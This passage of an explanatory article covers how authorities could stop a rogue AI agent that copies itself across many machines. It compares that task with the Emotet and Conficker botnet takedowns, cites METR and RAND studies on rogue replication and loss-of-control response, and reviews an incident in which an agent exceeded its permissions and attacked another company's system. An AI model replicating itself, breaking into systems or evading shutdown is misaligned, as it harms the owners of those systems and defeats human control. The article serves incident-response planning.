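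A takedown that misses some copies may only delay the group. If the number of copies doubles every week, a group that loses 99% of them recovers in less than seven weeks. The authorities would have to remove nearly all the copies at about the same time, or keep removing them faster than new ones appear.

### How police took down a botnet

Police have faced a similar problem with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that follow a criminal's orders. The operators of one botnet, Emotet, sold other criminals access to the infected computers. German investigators had been working on the case since 2018, and in January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet. The infected computers then contacted servers under police control, which sent them an update. In April the update removed Emotet, but it was spreading again by November.

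The police operation depended on the infected computers receiving commands from elsewhere. A copy of an AI that has its own weights and instructions doesn't need such commands, so the police might have no channel to take over. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues built is an intermediate case. Its copies on ordinary computers send their requests to a few captured GPU machines, so disconnecting those machines would leave the other copies without a model.

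The Conficker worm shows what can happen when copies of a program survive on neglected machines. It infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, even though Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it used. Security companies and internet registries blocked many of the web addresses where it looked for instructions, which largely kept its creators from using it. Years later, it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers because nobody had cleaned them. Most of those copies did little without instructions, but an AI agent on a forgotten server could keep making plans without them.

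### Deciding in advance who can stop it

Published work on emergency response doesn't offer an easy way to remove an AI that has spread widely. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) concluded that authorities would probably struggle to shut down agents running on many hidden clusters. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three last resorts: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. He doubted that any would work reliably, and the first two would do enormous damage to people who depend on the same networks as the AI.

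Acting earlier would be much less disruptive. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) focuses on detecting an incident, passing the warning to people who can act, and containing it. At OpenAI, the second step failed on 27 June. The on-call staff correctly linked the alert to the message board but decided the test could continue. A better rule would let any on-call employee pause a run immediately and require a senior person's approval to restart it. This would waste some computing time, but stopping a test by mistake does far less harm than letting an attack continue.

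Companies would also need to know whom to contact outside the company, and how soon. A company whose agent has just broken into someone else's system may be tempted to delay, so someone else should set the deadline. Governments have started to take an interest. METR's president testified on 30 September to the U.S. Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

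On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. If later agents leave less evidence, companies will have to find the gaps in their response without waiting for another attack. They could hold unannounced drills in which a harmless agent exceeds its permissions, and separately time how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and stop every copy. In the chatbot case, a faster decision could have saved more than two hours, and a faster alarm at most 15 minutes.
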